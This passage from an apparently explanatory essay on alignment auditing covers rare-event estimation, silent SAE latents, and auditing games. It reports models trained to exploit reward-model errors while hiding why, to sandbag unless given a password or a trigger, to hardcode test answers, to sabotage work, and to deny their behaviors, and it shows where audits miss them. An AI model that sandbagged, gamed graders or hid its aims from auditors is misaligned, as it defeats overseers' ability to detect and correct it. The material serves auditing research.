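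where $\mathbf{1}_A(y)$ is 1 if the event happens in $y$ and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 100,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence.

Angell and colleagues made the altered model by steering the original towards harmful answers. They needed 10–20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their main test, for events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling,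 even counting the computation needed for the adjustment. The events were simple, such as a certain word appearing in the output, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities.

The event could also be "this latent fires". Yang and colleagues' method needs a score that shows how close an output came to the event. A latent provides one in $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, the value the SAE computes before replacing negatives with zero, which varies even while the latent is off. Importance sampling therefore seems well suited to silent latents, although these papers don't try it.

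The altered model may make only one of several ways the event can happen more common. Suppose the assistant leaves a security hole in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the altered model makes the first common but not the second. In 999 out of 1,000 audits of 1,000 samples, the second never appears and the estimate is about one in a million, half the true value. In the remaining audit, it appears once, counts at full weight, and raises the estimate to about one in 1,000. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every audit underestimates the risk.

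Yang and colleagues warn that their penalty can't recover kinds of events that the score systematically misses, and that the usual check on the samples can look fine even when an important kind is missing. So importance sampling can measure a danger that auditors have described well, but a low estimate is weak evidence about versions of the danger they left out.

### Estimating a risk without finding an example

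Importance sampling still has to find at least one example of a rare event to give a nonzero estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that when researchers use it to search for prompts that make a model do something rare, it often finds none for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero, which is another null result.

The alternative is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, even if it has never done so. They fit a curve to the ten highest-risk queries and extend it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten. About a third of their forecasts of the highest risk were too low. The method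 assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use.

Wu and Hilton extrapolate from activations instead. They split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and pair every first part with every second part. If the parts are also independent, 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which may produce an output that none of the real inputs did. On transformers with one to four layers and outputs as rare as one in a billion, their method beat random sampling but did worse than importance sampling. The inputs were tokens drawn independently, and each rare output was a single token.

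One advantage of estimating an output's probability is that it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton observe that finding one would be practically impossible for some models, such as one that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of each hash is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu replace the assumption of independence with a series of steps. They start from typical activations, keep those closest to producing the rare output, generate new ones nearby, and repeat. If each of nine steps keeps one activation in ten, the estimate is one in a billion. Its accuracy depends on how well the researchers modelled the distribution of activations. Their method was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's, which tended to overestimate rare risks. But they note that cautious auditors may prefer overestimates,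 because an underestimate can lead them to miss a real failure.

Extrapolation would be risky for a silent latent. If its value before the cutoff is applied had to be six standard deviations above average for it to fire, a normal distribution would put this at about one token in a billion. But activations take extreme values much more often than they would under a normal distribution. A feature can also be absent on almost every token and strong on the few where it occurs, like the trigger latent that Zeng and colleagues described. Its values on ordinary tokens may then carry no information about the trigger, however carefully researchers extrapolate from them.

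Wu and Hilton suggest an ambitious way to deal with differences between testing and use. Researchers would design a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution. If the distribution gave a dangerous situation a probability of $10^{-30}$, the method would have to distinguish $10^{-30}$ from zero, a far smaller probability than the one in a billion that researchers have tested. Researchers would also have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

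### Inspecting a latent that has never fired

Auditors can also study a latent that has not fired in the sample by checking which words its direction makes more likely, or by comparing it with latents that point in similar directions. If its direction makes words such as "unreviewed" and "unattended" more likely, the latent is worth examining further even if it has not fired in a billion tokens.

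Such a guess is hard to confirm. *Follow the Features* (2026) identified four latents in a dictionary for Google's Gemma models as the most important for choosing training examples, and looked them up in a public database. Three had no recorded activations to check a description against, and one of those had no description either. Many other latents may be in the same position. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) had to pick 2,000 latents at random to get 250 active ones from one model, because many never reached its threshold on the evaluation text.

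Auditors could use an optimizer to search for an input that makes a dead latent fire. If they find one, they have an example to interpret and a starting point for targeted transcripts. They could also force the latent on and see what the model does. With about 22 million dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, they would have to automate this and accept many false alarms. But unlike a larger random sample, these methods could reveal what a latent does even if the text that activates it never occurs in the audit.

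## How often do searches find what was planted?

Researchers can measure a search's detection rate by planting a behavior in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Several teams have done this since 2025. They mostly planted behaviors rather than single features and gave the auditors tools besides a dictionary, so a success rate usually describes the whole audit. The dictionary's contribution is the difference between the success rates with and without it.

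### A model that plays to its grader

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers in place of human raters. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

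Four teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, but the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams. All four also studied the same model, so their 75% success rate is weak evidence of how often an audit would uncover a different hidden aim.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One researcher gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active latents, and within 90 minutes found one that fired on the documents about reward-model errors. The researchers found those documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt.

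The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom. Searching the training data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns more recipes. But the SAE latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched these latents on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this success depended on the SAE's training data. Working on the same model, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the data used to make the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the made-up documents.

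### Descriptions instead of latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the dictionary of latents with text descriptions. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The first copy is the activation verbalizer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. The descriptions can name anything language can express, so the method doesn't need a latent for each concept. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

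Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this on the model that tailors its answers to its grader. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only, and gave them to auditing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew of reward-model errors as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time.

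The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general. Searching its latents would therefore have revealed some of the quirks but not the motive behind them.

Even the 12–15% depended on a favorable choice of layer. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model errors. Results from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model included some of the quirks but no mention of reward models. Auditors who don't already know what was planted wouldn't have that earlier work to help them choose a layer.

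The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the made-up documents. This is fair, since a real auditor could do the same. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a verbalizer is a full language model and can infer things that the activation does not contain. A lucky inference still counts as a detection in a game, but it is weaker evidence that the model was using the concept at that moment.

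More training doesn't always improve the search. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained several versions of these tools on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them on tasks with known answers. All the scores rose early in training. Reconstruction then kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind a silent calculation or the period in which a text was written. An auditor who judged the tools by reconstruction alone would have picked a version that was worse at those tasks.

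Another test used models trained to conceal a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each one's activations differed from the original model's. Its method was worse than the best existing model comparison methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely. To make such comparisons, an auditor needs a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared.

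### What a 15% detection rate is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and runs a search that would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a null result lowers the probability to 8.6%. If the detection rate were 3%, the probability would fall only to 9.7%. The new method found the motive at least four times as often as the other tools, which is real progress, but a single failed search with it should reassure an auditor very little.

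Repeating the search seems to help a lot. If each run has a 15% chance of success, ten independent runs would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, and ten failures would lower the probability that a motive is present to 2.1%. But the 15% comes from many runs on one model. It measures how consistently the agent finds a motive it is able to find, and we can't infer from it how many other motives the agent would miss every time.

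### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Auditors need many models to see how detection varies between behaviors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

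An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and submitted ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
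| Many prompts for which it writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that force the first words of its answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second AI to write varied prompts, without examining the model's internals. Some other tools hindered the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

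SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool listed the latents most active on 50 generic questions, using public dictionaries that the company Goodfire had trained for the original Llama model. It had two of the weaknesses discussed earlier, because the dictionaries predated the planted behaviors and generic questions may not activate the relevant latents. For example, one model hid messages about AI welfare in its output only when its context suggested that it was generating training data for other models.

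The one clear success involved models that were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of these models, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE helped because its latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

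In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The SAE's active latents included a good clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent missed its meaning and went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The search failed at the last of the six steps, where a reviewer has to recognize what a label implies.

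Detection rates varied widely between behaviors around the average of 35.5%. When it could only chat with the model, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64. It rarely noticed when a model only praised Anthropic's researchers.

These differences matter when auditors repeat a search. If every behavior had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, five failed runs would reduce a 10% probability that a behavior is present to 1.2%. If the agent always found 35.5% of behaviors and never found the rest, the first failure would reduce the probability to 6.7% and the next four would not change it. The truth lies between these extremes, so auditors who multiply the average failure rate by itself for each run will be overconfident that the behavior is absent.

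### Would the model have told them anyway?

A tool can look useful even when auditors could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 versions of a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Each version learned to answer yes or no by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and the facts included how closely people were watching and whether logging was on. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one that cited irrelevant facts.

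An agent saw ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the answers to 90 more:

| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

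Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful and slightly misled the agent when they weren't. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, helped in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference.

Zhong and colleagues then checked the tools' readings without relying on the agent to interpret them. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, relevance patching scored above 0.79 at separating the facts in the rule from the others, and SAEs scored about 0.50. The SAE readings themselves were therefore at fault, and a null result based on them would be no evidence of absence.

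The researchers argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder, real cases. That is a reasonable general warning, but the setting was not easy for SAEs in every respect. The dictionaries were public ones for the original Gemma model, and the planted rules were arbitrary combinations of facts that had played no part in that model's training. A motive that a model has used throughout its training might have its own latent.

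### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the benchmark's agent always submits ten guesses, so AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, did include models without a planted behavior. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Cedar imitated a weaker model on almost everything unless it received a password. Oak failed only at hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented by four spaces instead of two.

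The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one, Oak, correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and said they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit to release. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. They caught Cedar because its scores jumped after training on a single worked example. They also cleared one innocent model, but they now missed Oak.

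After the second phase, the auditors had caught one of two underperformers and wrongly accused two of three innocent models. If those rates held in the long run, half of the underperformers but only a third of the innocent models would receive a clean verdict, so a clean verdict would raise a 10% suspicion that a model was underperforming to 14%. Five models are far too few to establish such rates, and the researchers say they can't estimate any. But the example does show that when a search has a 50% detection rate, a clean verdict may be no evidence of innocence, or even evidence against it, depending on the false alarm rate.

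The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Once the answers were known, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak with Goodfire's dictionary. In Cedar, a latent labeled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat. But it wasn't among the most active latents, and it was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. It stood out most when the researchers compared Cedar with the original model and with Cedar after it received the password, but the auditors could make neither comparison.

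False alarms would have been a problem here too. When the researchers ran the unmodified Llama model on the same tests, its most active latent was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign that the model was holding back. The researchers were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped, which is fair because they found the hints only after they knew where to look.

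Audits can do much better against models that don't hide their behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two models that weren't saboteurs. A researcher with about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts per model classified all five correctly within two hours. The audit examined only the models' behavior.

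The automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts from the other two included open statements of intent to sabotage. The agent flagged these statements individually but left them out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. If the researcher had read only the reports, the search would have produced null results for both models.

The perfect score is also imprecise because it comes from only five models. An audit with a true detection rate of only 37% would catch three saboteurs out of three about one time in twenty, and an audit that wrongly accuses 78% of innocent models would clear two out of two about as often.

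### Are planted behaviors easier or harder to find?

Auditors want to know how often they would find a danger that nobody planted, but planted behaviors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Several differences make them easier. Developers usually plant a behavior in a short, narrow burst of training at the end, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behavior that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more thinly. In the game with the reward-model errors, a small set of documents also explained everything wrong with the model, and real training data may contain no such set.

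Knowing that there is something to find also helps. The teams in that game had reason to keep looking when most people would have accepted an innocent explanation, and after a first period of free investigation they received one of the model's bad behaviors as a lead. Auditors' expectations can also mislead them. One innocent model in the sandbagging game was a copy of a small model the auditors already trusted, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, and put the chance that it was underperforming on purpose at 95%. They may have exaggerated that figure, since the rules rewarded high confidence.

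Other differences make planted behaviors harder to find. Researchers often train the model to deny the behavior, or choose a behavior to defeat the auditors. Cedar and Oak learned to underperform without having to reason about when or why. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to reason about it, which would give a search of its activations more to detect. The auditors in these experiments also had limited time, whereas Anthropic's researchers spent several person-weeks on the internals of Claude Opus 4.6.

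AuditBench shows how large these effects can be. It planted the same 14 behaviors in different ways, training some models on documents that described the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it. It then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models given documents and the milder training, and in 22.2% on models given conversations and the stronger training. After one failed search, a 10% suspicion would fall to 5.1% in the first case and 8.0% in the second, and nobody knows which case is closer to that of a dangerous feature that nobody planted.

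*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether tools that help with planted behaviors also help with behaviors nobody planted. The researchers collected odd behaviors of the second kind, such as a coding error that a model made because the names of two parameters misled it. They edited the prompts to see which changes affected each behavior, then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of an edit, either from the transcript alone or with help from an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. They chose these tools because each had helped in earlier games with planted behaviors, but none of them improved the predictions.

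The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both, and the tools almost never indicated that one caused the other. Searching for a hidden danger is a different task, because these behaviors were visible from the start. Most were also simpler than a scheme to fool a grader, which a model might represent more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can reveal what a model believes, but their result shows that a tool can succeed on planted behaviors and still fail on natural ones.

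Searches have also found problems that no one planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before there was a plausible reason to. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. But the researchers already knew about the behavior and were looking for its cause. They also don't report how many similar investigations failed, so this case can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

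### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would mix models that have a planted dangerous feature with innocent ones, and not tell the auditors how many of each there were. The innocent models would need some harmless quirks. In a practice round of the sandbagging game, where the innocent models had none, the auditors made no false accusations. In the real round, the other team had trained one innocent model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages partway through its reasoning, and the auditors suspected both.

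The auditors should be free to report that they found nothing, and should give a probability for each model. They would need many more models than most of these experiments had. To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 90% of a given kind of behavior, they would have to find it in 29 models out of 29. They would need a separate set of models for each kind of danger and each way of planting it.

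To measure what a dictionary adds, a second group of auditors should have the same time and transcripts but no access to the model's internals. The first group should use the dictionary they would use in a real audit, trained on the audited model with text they chose before the trial began. The results would understate the value of SAEs if the dictionary were a public one made for an older version of the model, and overstate it if the dictionary were trained on the planted documents.

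Developers could also save model versions that turned out to have natural flaws, such as the one that slipped into Russian, and give them to auditors who haven't heard of the problem. This would avoid most of the doubts about planting. But the collection would contain only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so it would probably overstate the detection rate for flaws that stay hidden longest.
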